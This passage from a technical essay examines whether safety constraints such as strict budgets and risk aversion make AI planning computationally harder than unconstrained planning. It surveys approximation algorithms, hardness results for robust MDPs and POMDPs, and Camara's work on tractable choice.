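The number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so the planner can't list an action for each one. Gan and Mandal's method instead has the agent remember two numbers, the reward and the cost it should achieve from now on. For every state, the planner works out which pairs of these numbers are achievable. It starts with a square that contains every conceivable pair, then repeatedly removes pairs whose cost exceeds the state's limit and pairs that no choice of action and later pairs can produce. When the agent acts, it finds action probabilities and a new pair for each possible next state that together produce its current pair.

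To finish in limited time, the planner uses a linear program to test each pair on a grid. The resulting policy earns a reward within ε of the best possible and exceeds each limit by at most δ. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the task's size, 1/ε and 1/δ.

This removes the exponential growth, but the method can still require a lot of computation. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1 and both margins are 0.1, the grid has about 16 million points per state at a discount factor of 0.9 and about 160 billion at 0.99. Gan and Mandal's implementation therefore uses mixed-integer programming to search for grid points that enlarge the set found so far, rather than testing every point.

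## When an approximately optimal plan is enough

An operator who must keep every run within budget gains nothing from letting the agent randomize, but may not need the exact optimum. Most of the theorems showing that planning under strict budgets is hard are about exact optima, so there may still be a fast algorithm for finding plans that earn slightly less than the best reward or slightly exceed the budget. This possibility is a second reason to doubt the premise that planning stays hard when the requirements are relaxed.

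A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) is an algorithm that takes a task and a margin ε and returns a policy that stays within the budget and earns at least V* − ε. Here V* is the most that any permitted policy can earn within the budget. In a relative version, the policy earns at least (1 − ε)·V*. The running time must be polynomial in both the task's size n and 1/ε. An algorithm that takes n^(1/ε) operations doesn't qualify, because a margin of 1% would require n¹⁰⁰ operations.

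A bicriteria approximation allows a policy to exceed the budget as well as earn less than the optimum. In McMahan's definition, an (α, β)-approximation earns at least V* − α and exceeds the budget B by at most β. An algorithm with this guarantee must either return such a policy or correctly report that no policy stays within B.

### Rounding the costs

Suppose the nuclear inspection robot gets a finer dosimeter. Its budget of 50 becomes 50,000, and the doses in the three rooms turn out to be slightly uneven.

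| Room | Reward | Dose | Dose rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 10,001 | 10,000 |
| Second | 100 | 20,003 | 20,000 |
| Third | 120 | 30,002 | 30,000 |

An exact knapsack table now needs a column for each total from 0 to 50,000. If the planner rounds each dose down to the nearest thousand, 51 columns are enough. The second and third rooms then appear to fit the budget exactly, and the planner chooses them for a reward of 220. Their true total dose is 50,005, which is 5 over budget.

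The excess could have been larger, but it would always be less than 3,000, because rounding lowers the dose in each of the three rooms by less than 1,000. In general, with H steps and a rounding unit of ℓ, the excess is less than H·ℓ, so a designer who can accept an excess of ε can set ℓ = ε/H. The reward is never below that of the best safe plan, because rounding down never raises a plan's total dose and so never excludes a safe plan. McMahan and Zhu use this method for anytime constraints.

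If the robot's dose must never exceed 50,000, the designer can subtract the largest possible error from that limit before planning. With the resulting budget of 47,000, the second and third rooms together no longer fit. The best choice is the first and third, with a reward of 180 and a true dose of 40,003. This is the true optimum, since the plan worth 220 exceeds the original limit of 50,000.

McMahan and Zhu prove that tightening the budget in this way always restores safety. But the resulting plan is only guaranteed to earn as much as the best plan for the smaller budget, which can be much less than the full budget allows. If the third room's dose were 29,997, the plan worth 220 would use exactly 50,000 and be safe, but the planner would still reject it and choose one worth 180. If the plant had a single room with a dose of exactly 50,000, the robot would earn nothing, however valuable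 the room. A finer unit allows a smaller cut, but any cut rules out a plan that uses the whole budget.

An operator loses less from this than the examples suggest. A plan that is safe at 50,000 and unsafe at 50,005 is worth having only if the operator knows the doses to within one part in ten thousand. With a dosimeter accurate to 1%, the operator couldn't tell whether the plan was safe.

McMahan and Zhu also measured the loss on random tasks with one state, two actions, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1. They compared the reward of a planner that could exceed the budget by 10% with the reward of one that used a tightened budget and always stayed within the original. The optimal reward lies between the two. They ran ten trials for each of five task lengths, from 10 to 50 steps, and the two rewards were close even in the trials with the largest gaps.

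Rounding made planning much faster. The exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximate one took about two seconds for 100 steps with a 10% margin. With a 100% margin, which lets the agent use up to twice its budget, it took less than a thousandth of a second. These tasks have only one state, so the timings show how the budget affects the computation but not how long a realistic task would take.

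### Rounding the rewards

A planner that rounds rewards can lose some reward, but it can't exceed the budget. McMahan's 2024 algorithm uses rounding to find deterministic policies under a single expected-cost, almost-sure or anytime constraint. It finds the lowest cost at which the agent can earn each amount of reward, then picks the largest amount that fits the budget.

The first step is to add a value demand v to the state, which is the expected reward the agent must still earn. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a demand for each state that might come next. These choices must satisfy

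r(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · v_s′ ≥ v

In the example of the robot with two deliveries and a weak battery, a charged robot can meet a demand of up to 4 on the last delivery at no cost by going slowly, or up to 10 at a cost of 0.3 by going fast. With a low battery, it can meet a demand of at most 4. To earn 17 over the day, the robot must go fast on the first delivery, which earns 10, and then earn an average of 7 on the last. It does this by setting a demand of 4 if the battery is low and 10 if it is still charged, which are equally likely, so the total cost is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A demand of 14 costs only 0.3, because the robot can go fast once and slowly once. Any demand above 14 costs at least 0.45, so with a budget of 0.3 the best deterministic plan earns 14.

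Because the planner settles the second delivery separately for every possible demand, it can work backwards despite the shared budget.

The second step avoids checking every combination of demands. If an action can lead to 1,000 states and there are 100 possible demands for each, the agent has 100¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign demands to them. Choosing among these is itself a knapsack problem. McMahan's planner goes through the next states one at a time and records only the probability-weighted sums of the demands so far and the lowest cost for each sum. This works for any constraint whose cost the planner can update as it adds each next state. For an expected-cost constraint, it adds the probability-weighted costs, and for an almost-sure constraint, it keeps the largest cost.

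Finally, the planner rounds the demands and their sums down to multiples of

δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1)

The unit has to be this small because a rounding error can arise for every next state at every step. Lower demands are easier to meet, so rounding never makes the planner overestimate a policy's cost. The planner therefore finds a policy within the budget whenever one exists, and that policy's value is at least V* − ε.

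The algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rewards are not too large. For very large rewards, McMahan replaces the evenly spaced grid with powers of 1/(1 − δ), which cover a wide range with few points. This gives the relative guarantee for non-negative rewards. The algorithm settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years, since Feinberg's hardness proof for deterministic policies.

### Budgets for the next state

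McMahan's 2024 method can't handle chance constraints or several budgets at once. McMahan presented an algorithm for these cases at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. It was the first polynomial-time algorithm with any guarantee for chance constraints.

The new algorithm adds an artificial budget b to the state in place of a value demand. This is the cost that the agent may still incur. With each action, the agent divides what is left among the possible next states so that

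c(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · b_s′ ≤ b

and the planner maximises reward. If the delivery robot has a budget of 0.45 for the day and goes fast on the first trip, it has an average of 0.15 left. It can assign a budget of 0 to the low-battery state and 0.3 to the charged state, which lets it go fast again when the battery allows. If there are several costs, b is a list with one entry for each.

The planner again goes through the next states one by one, but now it rounds each partial sum of cost up to a multiple of ℓ. It also relaxes the budget check by ℓ(S + 1), so that rounding can't exclude a plan that fits the budget. The final policy may exceed the budget because of the relaxed check, but McMahan proves that with ℓ = ε/(1 + (S + 1)H), the excess is at most ε and the reward is at least V*. The policy is therefore a (0, ε)-approximation.

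For a chance constraint, the planner first adds the running total of costs to the state. It then charges the agent 1 at the end of each run that has gone over budget. The expected charge is the probability of exceeding the budget, so the planner can treat the permitted probability as an ordinary expected-cost budget. Both quantities need rounding, and the guarantee becomes

P(C > B + ε) ≤ δ + ε

where δ is now the permitted probability. For a dose limit of 50, a permitted probability of 5% and ε = 0.001, the robot might exceed a dose of 50.001 in up to 5.1% of runs.

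This explains how McMahan could describe chance constraints as provably inapproximable in 2024 and then approximate them a year later. The earlier statement is about policies that satisfy the constraint exactly, and just finding one is NP-hard. The later algorithm may slightly violate both the budget and the probability limit, which is also why it can handle two strict budgets at once.

### Limits that can give a little

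Whether a small violation matters depends on what the limit represents. A permitted accident probability of 5% is rarely the point where harm begins, and planners can seldom estimate such probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point. The same is true of most limits on averages. For most physical limits, such as a robot arm's maximum torque, an engineer can leave a small safety margin.

Some strict limits apply to counts, such as at most two hard landings per mission. An approximate policy with ε = 0.5 meets this limit exactly, because its total is at most 2.5 and a count must be a whole number, so there are at most two hard landings.

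Limits are difficult when the agent can't exceed them and can't stay well below them. For example, an ambulance with a 50-litre tank may need 49.9 litres of fuel to reach a hospital. A planner that sets aside 1% of the tank for rounding errors will report that the trip is impossible. The same happens with the two motors that can each take 15 units of wear and must share jobs that cause 30.

As with the inspection robot, a designer can tighten the limits before running the 2025 algorithm. The algorithm then either returns a policy that meets the original limits or correctly reports that no policy meets the tighter ones. In the second case, the designer still doesn't know whether any policy meets the original limits. The NP-hardness remains in this gap between the original and tighter limits. A smaller ε narrows the gap but increases the running time.

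### Polynomial but expensive

A defender of the second premise can answer that an algorithm may run in polynomial time and still be far too slow. The running times of McMahan's algorithms bear this out. For m constraints, the time his 2025 planner needs is at most of order

H^(m+1) · S^(m+2) · A · N² · (R/ℓ)^m

where N is the number of budget levels, R is the range of costs in a single step, and R/ℓ is the number of rounding steps in that range. Ordinary backward induction takes H·S²·A. With 100 steps, 1,000 states, one constraint, 100 budget levels and 100 rounding steps, the ratio of the two is

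H · S · N² · (R/ℓ) = 100 × 1,000 × 10,000 × 100 = 10¹¹

A laptop that needs three seconds for backward induction would need about ten thousand years.

This is an upper bound, so the algorithm may be much faster. Counting the operations in McMahan's proof directly gives a ratio of about 10⁸, or about ten years on the same laptop. But 100 budget levels are far too few for his guarantee, which requires a rounding unit of about ε/100,000 in this example. If ε is as large as the range of costs in one step, his bound for the complete algorithm is 10²⁴ times that of backward induction. The exponents in his bound also rise with the number of constraints, from H⁷·S⁶ for one to H¹³·S¹⁰ for two.

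Planners designed for particular kinds of constraint need much less computation. If each action has a fixed, positive cost, McMahan and Zhu's rounding method enforces an anytime budget to within 1% by tracking H/ε = 10,000 cost totals. This multiplies the computation by about 10,000, regardless of the number of states.

| Requirement on the policy | Method | Operations relative to backward induction |
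|---|---|---|
| One expected-cost budget, randomized | Search over penalties | About 22 |
| One anytime budget, exceeded by at most 1% | McMahan and Zhu, rounded costs | About 10⁴ |
| One budget kept exactly, deterministic, reward within 1 of the best | McMahan (2024), faster version | At most about 10¹⁴ |
| One budget of any standard kind, 100 levels, no guarantee | McMahan (2025) | At most about 10¹¹ |
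| The same, with an excess of at most one step's cost range | McMahan (2025) | At most about 10²⁴ |

The entries assume 100 steps, 1,000 states, and rewards of at most 1 per step. The last three ignore constant factors.

The large numbers in the table make the theorems in McMahan's 2024 paper weak evidence that safe agents can plan with little computation. Replacing an exponential overhead with a polynomial one helps little in practice if the polynomial is of the tenth degree. An overhead that grows with the number of states also fails Christiano's criterion of competitiveness. The numbers don't prove that safe planning must be slow, however, since nobody has shown that these algorithms are the fastest possible, and the paper leaves open whether faster ones exist.

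### Approximating a limit on variance

Running times are also a problem for agents with a limit on the variance of their total reward, W. When rewards are whole numbers, Mannor and Tsitsiklis add the running total to the state. Their algorithm works with the achievable pairs of E[W] and E[W²], which form a polygon that linear programming can handle. The set of achievable pairs of mean and variance can have an irregular shape that it can't. The algorithm cuts the range of possible means into thin slices. For each slice, a linear program finds the smallest E[W²], and the algorithm subtracts the square of the slice's upper end to estimate the lowest variance. It then takes the smallest estimate among the slices at or above the required mean.

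Let v*(λ) be the lowest variance with a mean of at least λ. The algorithm's estimate lies between v*(λ − ν) − ε and v*(λ + ν) + ε, where ν is a second margin. The estimate is therefore nearly right for a required mean close to λ, but not necessarily for λ itself. Mannor and Tsitsiklis didn't know how to approximate v*(λ), which can change sharply when the required mean changes slightly.

The running time is polynomial in the size of the rewards, 1/ε and 1/ν. With rewards between −10 and 10, 100 steps and both margins equal to 1, the algorithm as described has to solve about six million linear programs. For a task with 1,000 states, each program covers about two million combinations of state and running total at every step. If the rewards are not whole numbers, the planner rounds them first, which adds a small error.

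### Where approximation is hard too

Some problems stay NP-hard even when the designer accepts a margin on both reward and budget. One cause is a large number of constraints. McMahan's 2025 algorithm runs in polynomial time only if the number of constraints is fixed. If a patrol robot must visit every site on a map, and each site adds a constraint, finding a nearly safe policy means finding a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits each site once. A small margin doesn't help, because a robot on a fixed route either visits a site or misses it.

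Approximation can also be hard when large costs cancel out. Suppose a robot with an energy budget of 50 units uses a million units and recharges by almost as much. A rounding error of 0.01% is then 100 units, or twice the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that such problems are NP-hard to approximate if single costs can be exponentially larger than the budget. In their driving example, driving down a single road would have to use vastly more fuel than the tank holds, so the problem doesn't arise in many real tasks.

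The case is more serious when a designer doesn't trust the transition probabilities. The designer can list several possible models of the world and look for the policy whose worst expected cost across those models is lowest. This problem is called a robust MDP. Robust MDPs are closely related to risk aversion because, as Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out, optimising a coherent risk measure such as CVaR amounts to planning for the worst of a family of models.

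*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even a roughly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the list of models is finite. The theorem covers every margin of error below 0.5·γ³/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and each step costs between 0 and 1. For γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost can't exceed 10, and getting within 3.6 of the optimum is NP-hard. Evaluating a given policy is easy, since the planner can compute its cost in each model and take the highest.

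Kitamura and colleagues also correct earlier claims that a standard method of gradual improvement always finds a nearly optimal policy. In their counterexample, which has three states, two actions and two models, one policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another 0.1. Every small change to the first policy makes it worse, so a planner that starts there and takes small steps never reaches the second.

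Designers can avoid this hardness by using what theorists call a rectangular set of models, in which the worst case varies independently for each state and action. They can then find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, but it may be too cautious. If a strike will close only one of two bridges, a rectangular set also includes the case in which both are closed, and a delivery robot that plans for that case may never leave the depot. Adding safety constraints makes planning hard again. Kitamura and colleagues prove that just deciding whether there is a policy that meets several constraints in every model of a rectangular set is NP-hard.

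The second premise therefore holds for robust planning even when designers accept approximate answers, while a rival that trusts a single model only has to solve an ordinary MDP. The theorems apply to policies that depend only on the current state, so they don't cover a robot that can try the north bridge, find it closed and remember this for the rest of the day.

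## Planning without constraints is often hard too

The third premise is that rivals that plan without constraints face no comparable hardness. The comparisons so far have supported this premise because they gave the rival an MDP with a complete list of states, and backward induction solves such MDPs quickly. Few tasks that a capable agent would take on come with such a list. Planning without a safety constraint can be as hard as the constrained problems in the earlier sections if the list is too long to write down, if the agent can't see which state it is in, or if its owner wants something other than the highest average total reward.

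### A warehouse with fifty facts

A warehouse described by 50 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a particular door is open, has about 10¹⁵ possible states. Storing one eight-byte number for each state takes nine petabytes. With ten actions that can each lead to any state, one step of backward induction takes about 10³¹ operations, or 400,000 years on a computer that performs 10¹⁸ operations per second. If each action can lead to at most ten states, the same computer finishes a step in a tenth of a second. But with 100 facts instead of 50, a step takes four million years even with that limit.

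Such a task can still have a short description. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk's *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* uses a small decision tree for each combination of action and fact. In its example, an agent builds a sand castle at the beach. Digging produces a moat with probability 1/2. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold off the waves, and 1/4 if there isn't. A warehouse with 50 facts and ten actions needs 500 trees, whereas a full table would have 10³⁰ entries for each action.

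When a planning problem has a short description, a fast algorithm must run in time polynomial in the length of that description, which is too little time to visit every state once. Littman and colleagues report that deciding whether some plan reaches a goal with a stated probability is EXP-complete for compact descriptions. If the plan may take only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

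Planning is also hard for agents that follow a short, fixed sequence of actions without looking at the results. Even computing the probability that a given sequence succeeds is hard, because the number of ways the run could unfold grows exponentially with its length. Finding a good sequence is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems that a computer could solve by guessing an answer and then checking it with a probability calculation of this kind.

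Accepting a slightly worse plan doesn't make planning tractable in general. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2001) proves that finding a policy within a fixed amount of the best reward is EXP-hard for compactly described MDPs, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. In the worst case, the unconstrained rival in the warehouse therefore faces a harder problem than an agent with a strict budget and a complete list of states.

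### States the agent cannot see

A robot's sensors rarely reveal everything that matters. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) models this by giving the agent, at each step, an observation that may fit several states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that planning for a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete in a POMDP, although it is in P when the agent can see the state.

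An agent that can't see its state has to use its past observations to judge where it might be. A sensor with two possible readings can produce about a million different histories in 20 steps, and a policy needs an action for each of them. When the agent can see its state, a 20-step policy for an MDP with 1,000 states needs only 20,000 entries.

Lusena and colleagues show that approximation is hard here too. A fast algorithm that always found a policy earning at least a fixed fraction of the best reward would imply that P = PSPACE. For policies that use only the latest observation, such an algorithm would imply that P = NP. They also cite a proof by Madani and colleagues that when the run has no last step, no algorithm, however slow, can give such a guarantee for policies that depend on the time and the latest observation. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* considers policies with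 a short description, which are the only ones a computer could store for a long task. Finding the best of these is NP^PP-complete.

By this measure, hiding the state makes planning harder than imposing a budget does. If an agent can see its state and must keep to one strict budget, McMahan's algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the best reward in polynomial time. There is no comparable guarantee for an unconstrained agent that can't see its state. Planning is harder still for a team of robots that each see only part of the state.

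These are worst-case results, like those about safety constraints. Lusena and colleagues note that existing algorithms are both fast and nearly optimal on many POMDPs. The theorems rule out a guarantee of this for all POMDPs. A defender of the third premise can't dismiss this hardness as unrepresentative and then treat the hardness of constrained planning as a practical obstacle.

### Limits that have nothing to do with safety

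Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018), in *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, argue that maximising subjective expected utility is intractable in most situations. This is the standard model of rational choice, in which a person weights the utility of each outcome by their own estimate of its probability. One of their examples is a knapsack problem, where the goal is to choose the most valuable combination from ten items without exceeding a weight limit of 265. Taking items in order of value per unit of weight gives five items worth 322 in total, with no room for another. The best combination has three items, weighs exactly 265 and is worth 375.

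For a delivery firm, the weight limit in the knapsack problem is how much its van can carry. A firm that ignores safety still has limited money, time and battery charge, and a strict limit on any of these creates the same knapsack problem as a strict limit on radiation. If the rival has such a limit, the safe agent's disadvantage is having one more budget to stay within.

Bossaerts and colleagues argue that a person whose choices always maximise expected utility has solved the hard problem, by whatever method. They are answering economists, who often reply that people only have to behave as if they maximised expected utility. They also describe an experiment in which people tried to solve knapsack problems with 10 to 12 items. About 77% found the best load in the easiest problems, where choosing items by value per unit of weight was enough, but only about 7% did in the hardest.

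Another defence is that people come close to the maximum. Bossaerts and colleagues respond that many problems are also hard to approximate. This is true, but their own example is easy to approximate, since rounding the values gives a fast algorithm that comes within 1% of the best load. Their argument shows that a reward-maximising agent can't always find the exact optimum, but it doesn't show that the agent must do badly.

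### The best of several attempts

Developers often let an AI system try a programming task or a mathematical proof several times and keep the best result. The goal is then to maximise

E[ max(W₁, W₂, …, W_K) ]

where W_i is the total reward of attempt i. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, study how to plan for this goal. In one of their examples, an agent has two attempts and can use a safe or a risky method in each. Suppose that the safe method earns 1/2 with a probability of 90%, and the risky one earns 1 with a probability of 25%. If the agent decides in advance to use each method once, its best result averages 0.5875. It does better by starting with the safe method and switching to the risky one only if the first attempt succeeds, which gives an average of 0.6075. After a success the agent has nothing to lose, so it can afford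 to gamble.

The agent therefore has to track both its best result so far and its total in the current attempt. Tracking both makes exact planning NP-hard, even with only two attempts. The proof relies on exponentially small differences in value, so an agent that can ignore them can round the rewards. Rounding each reward to a grid with spacing κ loses at most 2κH over H steps, and the running time is of order K·S²·A·H³/κ².

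The task from the earlier tables has 100 steps, 1,000 states and rewards of at most 1 per step. To come within 1 of the best achievable result with ten attempts, this method needs about four billion times as many operations as backward induction, ignoring constant factors. By comparison, keeping an anytime budget to within 1% multiplied the computation by about 10,000. In this case the agent without a safety constraint has the larger overhead, although a better algorithm might reduce it.

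Learning also takes more samples. Poiani and colleagues prove that an agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities needs about K times as many as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Small chances of a large payoff matter more when the agent has many attempts, so the agent has to estimate those chances more precisely.

Other goals are hard even to approximate. In *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026) consider a controller that must keep a system's probability concentrated on few states. The goal could be, for example, to keep a drug's molecules in the same part of the body at the same time. For some fixed margin of error, a fast algorithm for this problem would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP. But Akshay and colleagues classify the goal as a form of safety, so their theorem supports the first premise at least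 as much as it weakens the third.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

An agent that only maximizes reward still has to avoid destroying itself, because it can't collect any more reward once it is destroyed. If the agent doesn't yet know how its environment works, avoiding destruction can make planning hard even without a safety rule.

Suppose an agent must set 50 switches, once each and in order, to open a vault. The agent has a list of possible wirings, all equally likely. In each wiring, only three of the switches matter, and the vault opens as soon as the agent puts one of those three in the right position. If the vault is still closed after the last switch, it locks forever.

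Until the vault opens, the agent learns only that it is still closed, so its plan is a list of 50 switch positions. A plan that works for every wiring would solve a 3-satisfiability problem, with switches as variables and wirings as clauses. Finding the plan with the highest chance of success is therefore NP-hard, even though planning for any single known wiring is trivial and nothing in the vault is random.

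The problem is hard because failure is permanent. If the agent could try again, it could set all the switches up on the first pass and all of them down on the second, and the vault would open by the end of the second pass, whatever the wiring.

A Bayes-optimal policy is the best policy for an agent that starts with probabilities for different possible worlds and updates them as it learns. When mistakes can be undone, posterior sampling approaches this standard in the long run. The agent picks a possible world at random, in proportion to its current probability, and for a while does what would be best in that world. The computation is manageable if the list of worlds is short. But if a fatal action looks best in one of those worlds, an agent that keeps sampling will eventually try it.

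A roughly optimal plan is easy to find in the vault example. An agent that sets the switches at random opens the vault with probability 7/8, because it fails only when all three relevant switches are wrong. But it is NP-hard to guarantee a plan whose probability of success falls short of the best plan's by less than the probability of a single wiring.

### Risk neutrality and choosing one thing at a time

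Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, asks which preferences a decision maker can satisfy exactly in a reasonable time. The decision maker makes n separate choices, such as which version of each of n assets to buy, and the payoffs can depend on the same random events. With 50 assets and two versions of each, there are about 10¹⁵ possible portfolios, but a list of the available versions has only 100 entries.

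Camara calls choices rational if they maximise the expected value of some continuous utility function, and tractable if an algorithm can make them from any menu in time polynomial in the length of the menu's description. This tractability axiom is weak, since it permits impractical running times such as n¹⁰⁰. It applies to the rule for choosing rather than to a single choice, because an algorithm could memorise the answer for any one menu.

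The first theorem also assumes symmetry, which means that the decision maker doesn't care which asset a payoff comes from. If P ≠ NP, choices that are rational, tractable and symmetric must have a utility function of the form

u(x₁, …, x_n) = f(x₁) + … + f(x_n)

The decision maker can then make each choice without considering the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If someone cares only about total income, their utility function has this form only if it is linear in the total, which means they are risk-neutral.

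A small example shows why. Suppose each firm in a network sells a red bond and a blue bond, and an investor must buy one of the two from every firm. One of many equally likely events will occur, two for each pair of linked firms. In one, each firm in the pair pays $100 on its red bond. In the other, each pays $100 on its blue bond. All other firms pay nothing. If the investor buys the same colour from both firms in a pair, one event brings $200 and the other brings nothing. If the investor buys different colours, each event brings $100.

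A risk-neutral investor doesn't care about colours and can buy any bond from each firm. A risk-averse investor wants different colours for as many linked pairs as possible. If three firms are all linked to each other, at most two of the three pairs can differ. Choosing the best colours for a large network is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

The example works for any strictly risk-averse utility function, including the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) that Forethought recommends for AIs. With a risk aversion of 0.01, the expected utility in a pair's two events is 0.63 if the colours differ and 0.43 if they match. Camara's theorem doesn't mention CARA but covers it, because CARA isn't linear. The proof uses problems related to satisfiability and covers every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate terms.

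Planning on these menus is therefore tractable for an agent that is risk-neutral about a total and intractable for one that is risk-averse about the same total, which supports the first premise. But the theorem also covers risk-seeking investors. If one firm in each pair pays on the opposite colour, different colours bring either $200 or nothing, and an investor who likes risk has to solve the maximum-cut problem. A firm that goes bankrupt if its income falls too low, or that wins a market only by beating everyone else, isn't risk-neutral about its income either. The theorem counts against the third premise for such rivals.

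Even a risk-neutral rival's planning problem is easy only if it can make each choice separately. Camara points out that adding other menus, such as those with a spending limit, can never make more utility functions tractable. An investor who can't afford every asset again faces the knapsack problem.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that planning with entropic risk, which ranks gambles as CARA does, is easy in a listed MDP, because the two planners have different information. In an MDP, the agent observes each new state, and the probabilities of the next transition don't depend on how the agent got there. The investor has to buy every bond before learning which event will affect them all. If the bonds' payoffs were independent, the expected exponential of the total would be a product with one factor for each bond, so an investor with CARA could choose each bond separately.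 With CARA, a planner can therefore ignore its past earnings, but it still has to account for hidden risks that its choices share.

### When some choices depend on others

Most decisions aren't symmetric. In another of Camara's examples, a person decides where to live and what to buy. Snow boots are worth more in Chicago and gasoline is worth more in Los Angeles, but within either city, the value of the boots doesn't depend on whether the person buys gasoline. The person can therefore consider each product separately to find the best purchases for each city, and then compare the cities. With two cities and 20 products to buy or not, this takes 80 small evaluations, while trying every combination would take about two million.

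Camara calls methods of this kind dynamic choice bracketing. Their speed depends on how much the decisions interact. The interactions form a network in which each decision is a point, and two points are linked if the value of one decision depends on the other. The measure of interaction is the size of the largest fully linked group you can produce by deleting points and links or merging linked points. Camara proves that rational choice is tractable if this size grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions and, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, intractable if it grows faster.

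One way to compare a safe agent with its rival is by how many links between decisions each must plan around. A shared budget or a concave utility of the total reward links every decision to every other, while a risk-neutral objective with separate rewards creates no links. If the rival's decisions are already densely linked, for example because the company's products compete with each other, the safety requirement may add few new links.

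### Doing better by looking irrational

An agent whose true objective is intractable can maximise a simpler utility function instead, or it can look for approximately good choices. Camara proves that, for many objectives, maximising a simpler utility function can be disastrous, including when the objective is the square root of total income, a common model of risk aversion.

Suppose an investor must choose between two versions of each of 100 assets, and one of 102 equally likely events will occur. The first version of asset i pays 1 only in event i. The second version pays 1 in events 101 and 102. A risk-neutral investor always takes the second version, because it is twice as likely to pay. The portfolio then pays 100 with a probability of 2/102 and otherwise nothing. Judged by the square root of income, it is worth

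(2/102) × √100 ≈ 0.20

A greedy method takes the assets in order and picks whichever version adds most to the expected square root, given the choices already made. It takes the second version of the first asset and the first version of all the others. This portfolio pays 1 in all but one of the 102 events and is worth 0.99, the highest value any portfolio can have. With more assets, the value of the risk-neutral investor's portfolio falls towards zero as a fraction of the best value.

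Camara's last theorem generalises this example. For these objectives, tractable choices that exactly maximise some utility function cannot guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. The greedy method guarantees at least half of the best value, however many assets there are. Its choices depend on the order of the assets, so they violate the axioms of expected utility. They look irrational to an outside observer but serve the investor's real goal better.

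The guarantee holds for any increasing, concave utility of total income, including CARA, as long as no payoff is negative. A designer can therefore build a risk-averse agent that makes tractable and reasonably good choices, if exact consistency isn't required. This weakens the second premise, although a guarantee of half the best expected utility is modest.

Camara's later article *Tractable Choice* replies to the objection that worst cases are rare. Suppose an algorithm takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. An agent could stop it after a minute and accept a poor answer on the other 1%. Camara agrees that this may be perfectly reasonable, but the agent is then no longer rational in the standard sense, which requires the best choice every time. A competing company doesn't need to meet that definition, and neither does a safe agent, except where a poor answer would break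 its constraint.

### What remains of the safe agent's disadvantage

Even if both agents face hard problems, one can be better off than the other. Suppose a planner can examine 10¹² possible courses of events and has ten options at each step. It can then look 12 steps ahead. If a constraint makes each course of events take a thousand times as long to examine, the constrained planner can look only nine steps ahead in the same time. Both searches grow exponentially with the number of steps, but the unconstrained planner sees three steps further. A constraint that bans actions can have the opposite effect. If it leaves five options at each step, a planner that examines 10¹² courses of events could look 17 steps ahead.

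If the search for a plan ends early, an unconstrained rival can use the best plan it has found, but the safe agent may not have found any permitted plan. With two strict budgets, even finding one can be NP-hard. This matters less if the agent has a safe fallback, such as staying in the depot.

A fair comparison must therefore give both agents the same task description, the same sensors, the same objective apart from the safety requirement, and the same standard for a good enough plan. Comparing an exact constrained planner with an unconstrained one that uses shortcuts would exaggerate the disadvantage of the safety requirement. So would comparing a constrained agent in a warehouse with an unconstrained one in a ten-state textbook example.

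When the tasks are matched, adding a strict budget often leaves the complexity class unchanged. In the warehouse, a planner can record the cost so far as a binary number and treat each digit as another yes-or-no fact. A budget with 1,000 possible totals adds ten facts to the original 50. The result is an unconstrained task with some banned actions and a slightly longer description. When the state is hidden, the planner can record the highest cost at which the agent could have reached each possible state, which takes only a polynomial amount of memory. The constrained problem can't be easier in general, because a budget may be too large to rule out any plan.

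| Task | No constraint | One strict budget, costs never negative |
|---|---|---|
| Listed states, visible | P | NP-hard |
| Listed states, hidden, limited number of steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact description, polynomial number of steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Compact description, no limit on steps | EXP-complete | EXP-complete |

The jump from easy to hard happens only in the first row. But a problem that stays in the same complexity class can still take much more computation. Ten extra facts multiply the number of states by about a thousand, and recording costs with 64 binary digits could multiply it by about 10¹⁹.

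Limits on averages and probabilities behave similarly if the agent may randomize. For compact tasks without a step limit, a planner can list every state, with running totals if necessary, and solve a linear program in exponential time. Some indirect support comes from Littman and colleagues, who judge plans by whether the probability of success reaches a threshold and report that this is essentially equivalent in difficulty to maximising expected discounted reward.

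The argument doesn't cover deterministic policies under an expected-cost constraint. For them, writing out the list leaves an NP-hard problem of exponential size, so the constraint might move the task into a higher complexity class than EXP.

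## What safety has cost in measured systems

Hardness theorems describe the worst tasks a planner could meet, so only experiments can show how much time or reward a particular safe agent gives up. But a safety requirement can lower an agent's score for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to find a good plan, so a measured loss counts for or against the argument only once its cause is known.

### Why the worst cases may be rare

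The nuclear inspection robot's planning problem is NP-hard, but some instances are easy. As the planner goes through the rooms, it can discard a plan if another earns at least as much for no more radiation. For example, it can discard the plan of entering only the third room, which earns 120 at a dose of 30, because entering the first two earns 160 at the same dose. The planner's running time depends on how many plans remain.

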